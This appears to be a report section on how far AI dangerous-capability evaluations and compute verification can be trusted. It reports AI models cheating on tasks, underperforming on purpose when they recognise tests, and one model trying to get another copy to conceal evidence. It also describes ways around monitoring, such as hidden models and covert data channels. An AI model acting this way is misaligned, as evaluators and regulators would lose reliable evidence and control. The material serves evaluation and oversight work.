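Suppose a zero-knowledge proof or a sealed computer has confirmed that the developer's model in the running example completed 24 of the 200 tasks. That score describes one set of attempts. It doesn't show that the model would fail with every user and every method, so readers still don't know whether it could help someone carry out an attack.

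Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much. When it fails, they learn much less, because another prompt, tool or round of training might have produced a success. Tests therefore set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell when testers have reached a model's best performance.

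### What the inference assumes

The inability argument relies on three assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list in *Declare and Justify*: the evaluators considered every relevant threat, the test matches the dangerous task, and the evaluators drew out enough of the model's ability. If the danger is misuse, they must draw out at least as much as a determined attacker could.

A test matches the dangerous task only if that task requires the skill the test measures. Suppose a model fails a test that asks it to write attack software from scratch. An attacker might instead ask it to adapt existing software, a task the test didn't cover.

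A model can also narrowly fail every part of a test. An attacker might then supply the missing skill by pasting a manual or a few worked examples into the prompt, since language models can learn from such material. Barnett and Thiergart consider it hard to predict from the failures alone whether this would work.

Evaluators can study each assumption separately, and some of the evidence is now quite detailed.

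### A laboratory trial with novices

Most published biology tests put written questions to a model, but the threat is a person working in a laboratory with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

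| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks (the main planned measure) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from an analysis designed after the results | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Neither measured difference in the table is statistically significant. The gap in cell growth was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% for the AI group and 62.5% for the other group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

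The trial in the first row was too small to show that AI gives novices no help, though a developer could quote it as proof. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The results do support the narrower claim that these models probably didn't multiply these novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

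Whether that limit applies to a real threat depends on how closely the trial resembled one. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and a more practised user might have got more help from it. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

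The trial also shows that a *high* test score can mislead. Leading models outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may not know which questions to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. A written test can therefore overstate the danger from beginners, though people who can correct such mistakes may be more dangerous than the score indicates.

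### How hard the testers tried

Tests have greatly underestimated a model's ability before. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software. Barnett and Thiergart report that its success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If the danger threshold had been 50%, the original result would have looked safer than the running example's 12%, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

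Even when testers agree on what a model did, they may not agree on what it can do. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

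| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's success rate substantially. In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, completes eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first method puts the model below 50%.

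None of these methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Counting it as a success treats a shortcut as equal to the real skill, although in a test of hacking ability, finding hidden code might be part of that skill. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

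METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own measurements and not on a low score that METR obtained itself. A cryptographic proof of the 11.3-hour figure would not have settled the dispute, which is over the scoring rule.

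### When a model recognises a test

Testers also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR had access to the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, but did not report how often the model recognised a test. Even an exact count from that text could be too low, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it had.

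The rate would help readers interpret a score. In this invented example, two models each complete 24 of 200 tasks:

| | Tasks recognised as a test | Completed | Other tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 3 (5%) | 140 | 21 (15%) |
| Model B | 180 | 14 (8%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |

Both developers could truthfully report 12%. On the tasks the models didn't recognise as tests, Model A scores far below a 50% threshold and Model B reaches the threshold, although 20 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Model B may score lower on the tasks it recognised because artificial-looking tasks are also harder. A model could also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, either because someone trained it to or because the habit emerged in training.

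METR sees the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol as partly good news, because OpenAI detected incidents and reported them to METR, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already include attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says that pre-release testing can't settle whether a clean record is genuine, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

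### What evaluators can do with more access

Outside evaluators have often said that they lacked the access or time to find a model's limits. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, according to its *Evaluation reports*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR describing that work as relatively short and limited to simple supporting software. METR wrote that "higher performance [on benchmarks] is possible with more elicitation effort," so the test did not establish how much better o3 could do.

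Evaluators had given similar warnings about earlier models. METR found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities. The American and British government institutes that tested o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), called their results a partial assessment and said nobody should take them as showing that the system was safe to release.

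Charnock and colleagues propose three *Access Levels* to describe what an outside evaluator receives. These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which rank how much an auditor must take on trust. Each Access Level includes everything in the levels below it:

| | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Questions and answers, including the chain of thought, a helpful-only version and the option to turn off safety filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, and brief statements about the company's own test results | At least 20 business days |
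| Access Level 2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days |
| Access Level 3 | A full view of the model's internal computations, the ability to alter them, and more control over how to train it | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

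Charnock and colleagues suggest Access Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and expect evaluators with that access to find mainly obvious problems. They recommend Access Level 2 for significant jumps in capability and say companies could provide it today. Access Level 3 might suit a release decision that depends on the evaluation. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluation that had used full internal access to a company's private model.

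Current practice can fall short of even the lowest access level. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the minimum. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received answers, chains of thought and a version without safeguards. Together, these are close to the model access at Access Level 1.

The word probabilities at Access Level 2 can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives the correct short answer to a dangerous question once in 500 attempts. An evaluator who can only read its answers needs about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can look up the correct answer's 0.2% probability directly. The probabilities are less useful for long tasks, where a success can take many forms. They can also reveal a model's size and design, so developers have a reason to withhold them. Enclaves might let evaluators use deeper access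 without taking those details with them.

### Questions, training and internals compared

Experiments on public models give some idea of what evaluators miss when they only ask questions. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with a small language model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. They applied several published methods for removing that knowledge and then tried to recover it. The next table shows the results for four of the methods. The last column gives the best result from either altering the model's internal computations or training it further.

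| Removal method | Score after removal | Best score using prompts | Best score after altering the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

In an ordinary test, the ELM version would have scored no better than guessing. Clever prompts would have raised its score to 38%, still below a 50% threshold. Only changes to the model itself restored the full original score. The TAR version resisted these attempts best, but it had lost so much general ability that it often struggled to write fluently.

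Che and colleagues tested 65 versions, and in 64 of them further training recovered at least as much capability as the best of their prompts. When the UK's AI Security Institute supplied a private prompting method that most of the team had not seen, training did at least as well in 60. An evaluator who can train a model can therefore often estimate how well future prompts might work.

All the versions came from one eight-billion-parameter model, and Che and colleagues knew that it originally had the knowledge. With an unfamiliar model, a higher score after training could mean that the evaluator uncovered an existing ability or taught the model a new one. How much this distinction matters depends on the threat. If attackers can train the model themselves, because its weights are public or stolen, they benefit either way. If they can only send questions to a guarded online service, an ability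 that appears only after training is less relevant.

Looking inside a model might avoid this ambiguity. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing with questions alone to doing biology without a microscope. But a blind exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute was less encouraging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their ability during tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team spent 160 hours questioning the models and measuring their internals, but classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three ordinary models and missed one of the two concealing models. One internal measurement did point to a concealing model, but the same method also raised false alarms, and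 the team had trouble deciding which signals to trust.

The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance. However, training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in both of the models that had concealed their ability. The team still couldn't tell these models from ordinary ones, because the training sometimes improved ordinary models too. The restored score is more useful than the classification for judging whether a capability is absent, since an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can pass a danger threshold doesn't need to know why its first score was low.

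Training worked reliably only when it used examples of the same task. Both models that concealed their capabilities came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. The exercise also doesn't cleanly separate what the team learned by questioning the models from what it learned by examining their internals, since it used both methods in the first phase.

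### When an absence claim can be credible

Evaluators don't always need to find the limit of a model's abilities. A bridge inspector can approve a bridge for ten-tonne lorries without finding the weight at which it would collapse. Developers can make a similar argument if the model is far from the danger threshold, the testers tried hard to elicit the dangerous ability, and their methods have worked on models known to have it.

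**A wide safety margin** allows for some error in the measurement. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already found that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and escaping control, and it judged the new model to be another low-risk improvement.

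Such a margin can disappear quickly. If a danger began at a horizon of 40 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the upper end of the November estimate would be about one-seventh of that threshold. Seven months later, the upper end for GPT-5.6 Sol was 40 hours under METR's standard scoring and far higher when cheating attempts were excluded.

A margin is also reassuring only if it is larger than the improvement that better elicitation could bring. In the running example, the model scored 12%, which is 38 points below the threshold. The best prompts raised the ELM version's score by 14 points, which wouldn't close a 38-point gap, but altering that model raised it by 47 points, which would. This comparison is rough because the two tests measure different things. A developer could make a better one by publishing how much each elicitation method raised the score on its own test.

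**Documented elicitation effort** lets a verifier check part of the claim that a capability is absent. The developer could commit in advance to a number of working days, a computing budget and a list of methods, and the verifier could later check that it kept to them. If successive rounds of work raise the score from 12% to 19%, then to 22% and 23%, the shrinking gains are evidence that the testers are approaching the limit of their methods. A new method could still raise the score much further, as Project Naptime's software did for GPT-4 Turbo.

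The effort evaluators put into drawing out a capability should therefore match what a specific opponent could do. Evaluators can outdo amateurs more easily than they can outdo a government's specialists, and Barnett and Thiergart think it helps if evaluators can use a version of the model without safety training and are allowed to train it further. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights, because the thief can train the model too. It is much easier to support the claim that amateurs using a developer's public service can't do something than the claim that nobody can.

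This approach doesn't work well for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might use its abilities better than any human tester can elicit them, so testers are held to the wrong standard if they only have to outdo human attackers.

**Tests on models known to have the capability** show whether the testers' methods work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models whose developers deliberately hid some of their abilities. Because the researchers know what each model can do, they can measure how much of the hidden ability an elicitation method recovers. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover all of it. Experiments like this could help estimate how often a dangerous model passes a test, which is an input to the earlier Bayesian calculation.

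A convincing estimate of a method's failure rate requires testing it on many models. Taylor and colleagues' training method succeeded on both models that concealed an ability, but with only two models, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 78%. If a method succeeded on 50 models out of 50, that limit would fall to about 6%. The lower figure would apply only to models similar to those 50, and an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that stays hidden for other reasons.

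People can also write demonstrations only for tasks they already know how to do. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training a model on demonstrations may be unreliable when its hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write them. A developer could use this training to support a claim that its model can't carry out a known laboratory procedure, but nobody would have correct examples for testing a claim that the model can't help design a new kind of weapon.

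## Does the report cover every model the developer has?

Evaluators learn only about the model they test, however hard they work to draw out its abilities. An *identity gap* exists when the model in use differs from the one they tested because the developer has since trained it further, changed its safeguards or given it new tools. A *coverage gap* exists when the developer does not report a model, or leaves out one of its uses.

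Suppose the developer in the running example tests its model in March and reports the 12%. In April it connects the model to a command line and sells that version, which creates an identity gap. If its engineers also use a stronger model that appears in no report, there is a coverage gap too. The coverage gap is harder to find. Inspectors in Iraq similarly missed an undeclared programme before 1991.

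### Which version is under test?

In September 2026, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency had. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1, a restricted version with different safeguards. ENISA presumably knows what it is testing, but if the model fails to break into a system, the public would have trouble telling whether it lacked the skill or a safeguard blocked the request.

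A fingerprint of the weights reveals further training, because training changes the file. Safeguards and tools are often separate programs, so the fingerprint may not reveal new ones. Two systems with identical weights can therefore behave very differently. Cankaya's overview of a verification system, written at MIRI, includes a sample rule that would require developers to commit to every saved version of a model and to the scaffolds and other software used with it.

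Fingerprints also can't show whether a change was a trivial bug fix or a month of training in virology, so the parties still need a rule about which changes require a new test.

### Recognising a model by its replies

The least intrusive identity checks use only the text a model returns. Researchers developed them for customers who suspect a reseller is serving a cheaper model than the one they paid for. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor runs the claimed model privately and calculates how improbable each reply would be from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the probabilities of all the replies together. The method adjusts for this shift and then counts the replies that are still very improbable.

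In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave the method at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, the method almost never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. This matters for danger tests because a developer's tested and released versions are likely to be closely related.

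The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a private model. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that instead compares a suspect service with the developer's official one. In a trial with 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. The method can catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer, because it uses the official service as the standard. No method of this kind can test a model that has no outside users.

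Resellers also cheat for different reasons than a developer would. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) leaves out changes in how long a model reasons, because a reseller earns nothing extra from them when customers pay by the token. But in a dangerous-capability test, cutting the reasoning short could keep a developer's model below the threshold.

### Signed outputs and recomputation

A verifier can check much more if the developer cooperates by providing *signed outputs*. A signed output is a reply with a digital signature that covers the prompt, the reply and a fingerprint of the model. Altering the record later invalidates the signature. But a developer that controls the signing key could put the wrong model's fingerprint in the record. So either the key has to be in hardware that the verifier trusts, such as a secure enclave, or somebody has to rerun the work and compare the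 results, which is called *recomputation*.

Cankaya's design uses recomputation, in six steps:

1. *Network taps* on the data centre's outside connections send the verifier fingerprints of the passing data, and the developer keeps the data itself.
2. The developer lists which fingerprints belong to which job, and which model did the job.
3. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random.
4. The developer feeds the matching data into a sealed group of computers in its own building.
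5. These computers confirm that the data match the fingerprints, run the declared model on the same prompts and compare the results.
6. They release a verdict if they all agree. The group includes computers trusted by the developer, by the verifier and by a third party.

The sample can be small. If 300 randomly chosen records are all correct, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false, however many there are.

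Recomputation is harder because a model often gives different replies to the same prompt. This is partly because models are designed to choose words at random. The developer can deal with that by recording the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Rounding is harder to deal with, because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, the answer is 1,010.

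AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. The order slightly changes the total. When two words are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and got 80 different replies.

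Karvonen and colleagues solve this by tolerating small differences. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the developer's text, with the same seed, and checks which token the copy would pick at each point. More than 98% of tokens match. Where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version whose weights had been compressed to four bits each.

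The method was less sensitive when honest developers might be using several kinds of chip. Under that condition, it missed a simulated fault in one of the three models that picked 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely options. The team found that giving more weight to rare, large differences restored detection.

The developer can also record compressed samples of the model's internal numbers. Comparing these samples revealed the compressed copy after two tokens. But such a record shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could write a wrong answer itself, run the model over it and produce a valid record.

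Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that verifiers can demand an exact match. In Cankaya's experiments, outputs repeated down to the last bit when the chip type, software, weights, division of work among chips and number of requests handled together stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the number of requests handled together changes while a model is running, and a developer can record it with one extra number per step.

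Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need identical hardware. But the program isn't built for speed, and the complete test used a model with only four billion parameters.

Exact matching could even expose some undeclared work, because adding an extra request to the declared ones usually changes the rounding. But when the models read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests no longer affected the rounding.

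Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact matching is possible on fixed equipment, but they expect statistical comparison to remain necessary because companies use many kinds of chips and software. The disagreement is mostly about whether developers will keep and hand over such detailed records of how they ran each job.

### Accounting for every chip

A developer could pass all of these checks and still run an unreported model on machines whose work it never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the search for such work into two tasks: accounting for everything that known data centres do, and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre.

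One proposal for known data centres is *compute accounting*, in which the verifier estimates how much work the chips could have done and subtracts what it has confirmed. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier can account for 95% of those hours, including idle time and repairs, 10.8 million remain, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the whole period. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run.

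Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. The Pour Demain trial ran a model with about 744 billion parameters on eight chips, or 0.008% of the 100,000 in this example. A realistic account might reveal a large training run, or a thousand copies of such a model running inside the company, but it could not rule out a single hidden copy.

The verifier first needs to know how many chips there are. Inspectors could count them and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments allowed the access. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and a state could spread its training over many small sites. The verifier could also work out roughly where new chips are from how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but someone who extracted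 a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Power meters provide a rough check on the total amount of computing in a data centre. If the centre uses more electricity than its declared work should require, it may be running undeclared work or have undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify the kind of work from power use alone if a state were trying to disguise it.

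Network taps can catch the results of hidden work as they leave the building. The device Cankaya and colleagues propose would also remove messages hidden in the timing of the traffic or in packet headers. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Data could still escape by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below about a kilobit per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, copying 744 gigabytes of weights would take nearly 190 years. But text, at about 17 bits per token, could leave at almost 60 tokens per second, fast enough for someone outside to use a hidden model.

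Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical limit that requires no access to code. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. The group could still run an undeclared model.

A memory check is a more direct way to find a hidden model. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random numbers and then asks for some of them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so the machine can answer correctly only if it has overwritten everything else or fetches the numbers from another machine. Fetching is slower, since a request to another server takes one or two microseconds and reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their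 disks would take hours, but knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. The check also covers only the moment when it is run, since the developer could later reload a hidden model from a machine that nobody checked.

Baker and colleagues add three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An employee may know about an unreported model that no sensor would detect. How well this works depends on how many people know about the model and how loyal they are to the company.

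### The RAND, Oxford and MIRI designs

The three organisations combine these methods in different ways. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, is the Oxford design.

| | RAND: Baker and colleagues | Oxford: Harack and colleagues | MIRI: Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | The results of confidential analysis of data from chips, networks and sensors, plus whatever staff disclose | The results of private computations in a data centre that both sides have checked | Fingerprints of the traffic, then a verdict on each sample |
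| What the design assumes | A serious violation takes thousands of chips and several months | Engineers can build monitoring hardware, and a data centre, that both sides trust | Guards control the building, little data escapes past the taps, and reruns match exactly |
| When it could be ready | The methods that rely on people, with little preparation; the hardware, only after substantial progress in research | After five years of serious effort | In principle soon, because the parts exist, but the design is a working draft with open engineering problems |

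The three opinions are not independent, because Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford report. All three designs are meant to work between rival states, which is harder than supervising a company that must obey the law. Scher and Thiergart say that many of the mechanisms would also work for domestic regulation.

The MIRI design reveals the least in normal operation, but failures can leak information. If the verifier's computer is rigged to give a wrong answer, the missing verdict conveys one bit of information, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. A mismatch also doesn't show who caused it, or whether it came from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every bug as a violation would soon destroy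 the agreement.

Harack and colleagues make the most optimistic case, arguing that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. They reach this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms may improve rapidly and that an agreement may have to cover secret military uses. They also point out that cryptography already supports verification across the internet.

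The agreements their report rates as verifiable today are mainly ones to share knowledge or chips, or to pool resources for a common goal. The rules that would help with a coverage claim are those on what data centres compute, and the report rates these as not verifiable today. The comparison with the internet has a similar weakness. A browser can confirm that it has reached the right website, which is an identity claim, but not that the site's owner has no other servers.

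The Oxford design also needs equipment that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya considers it almost impossible for rival nations to trust the same chip. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The MIRI design is meant to avoid the problem by sharing only simple parts, such as glass-fibre splitters, that inspectors can examine under a microscope. Nobody has built the whole system yet, so it isn't clear that this works better in practice.

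### Prototypes

Two companies are building parts of such systems, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is preparing a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' comparison method on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification methods. The post reports no test results from either project.

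According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company's first setup is small, with two servers of eight H100 chips each. Lucid will use it to test three claims, including one about where computing takes place. The red team sets its own plan without showing it to Lucid, and the results will be public even if the methods fail. This should make the results more informative than a company's own demonstration.

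Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, which describes early experiments on erasing the memory of H200 chips, reports that the devices hide the details of their memory from users and that a small part may be impossible to overwrite. If 1% of a server's 1,000 gigabytes could not be erased, those 10 gigabytes could hold a model with ten billion parameters at one byte each. *Fides*, an open-source project that builds on Amodo's approach, reports that Amodo graded 17 strands of the required engineering work and listed four as active and six as not started.

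### Why computing use is only a proxy for capability

Even if these systems worked and a verifier could account for every chip, the verifier would know how much computing went into each model but not what the model could do. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on training compute as one of their examples, but they expect it to be difficult to verify, and they call the size of a training run only "sometimes a proxy" for risk.

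Better algorithms weaken such a limit over time. Bucknall and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continues, a training run just within the limit would, after two years, achieve what had previously taken eight times as much computing. A developer could then obey the limit and still produce a model that it was meant to prevent.

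A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their mathematics tests. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover how developers run and refine models as well as how they first train them. Cankaya thinks totals, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, are too coarse to catch covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every computing job.

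Baker and colleagues add that proving a developer stayed below a limit does not show that the limit was the right one. Compute accounting is more useful for finding models that need testing. In the example with 100,000 chips, the missing 10.8 million chip-hours would not prove that the developer had a dangerous model, but they would give a regulator good reason to ask what those chips had produced.

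## Who must choose the tests and act on the results?

A regulator that finds 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours can't learn much more unless it has the right to question the developer, run its own tests and penalise a refusal. Better cryptography and hardware don't give it those rights. In most current arrangements, the developer chooses the test, the evaluator, the timing and how much of the result to publish. It can use any of these choices to give a false impression with accurate data, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests for about six years.

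### How Volkswagen passed, and how it got caught

Before a manufacturer can sell a car in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify that the car meets the limits on exhaust gases. In the laboratory test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a schedule of speeds that the government publishes in advance. Manufacturers do most of this testing, and the EPA repeats some of it.

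From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesels contained software that weakened their emission controls outside the laboratory. The software recognised a test by checking the speed, the air pressure, the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The certification data were therefore accurate measurements of real cars, and a cryptographic proof of each reading would have been valid.

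In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They took one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit that paid for the work, had not set out to catch anyone. It hoped to show that diesels could stay clean under strict American limits. The researchers measured nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and irritate the lungs:

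| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit on most routes |

Both Volkswagens passed the official test in California's own laboratory. Three cars are a tiny sample, but measurement error couldn't plausibly explain a factor of 15, and the BMW's results made it hard to argue that no diesel could do better.

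The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars that December to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars in 2015, found little improvement, and began adding tests outside the standard schedule. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, after regulators made clear they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

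The road tests revealed the discrepancy, but it took another 16 months, repeated testing by a regulator and a threat to sales to get an admission. AI researchers would find even the initial independent testing harder. Anyone can drive a car without the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders can question a public AI model, but its safeguards may block the questions needed to test for dangerous capabilities, and they can't question an internal model at all.

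### What the developer chooses

The developer in the running example chose its own 200 tasks. Suppose it selected them from a pool of 1,000, of which the model can complete 500. By picking 176 tasks that the model fails and 24 that it completes, the developer could truthfully report a score of 12%. A random selection of 200 would almost certainly have given a score between 40% and 60%. To prevent this, a verifier needs the right to choose the tasks and the elicitation methods, and should choose them after the developer has committed to the model's weights.

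A developer can also look for a lenient evaluator. Suppose five firms could do the work, and each has an independent 30% chance of judging a borderline model safe. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and a developer that sounds out all five before signing a contract can hire that firm. Even without this search, a firm may be lenient with a client because it wants the contract renewed. A public body could appoint the evaluator instead, or the developer could be required to disclose every firm it approached.

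A developer can also weaken a test through its timing, by inviting evaluators before the final round of training or too close to the release for them to follow up on a strange result. Evaluators need the right to demand more data, such as a later version of the model or the transcripts behind an odd score. California's regulator followed up in a similar way when it retested the recalled cars.

The developer may also decide what to publish. An evaluator that can publish its own conclusions, and state how redactions affect them, doesn't depend on the developer to report bad news. But publication alone didn't get Volkswagen to confess. Someone also needs the power to impose a penalty or block a sale, and evaluators need a way to report their findings to them.

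### Who inspects under arms-control treaties

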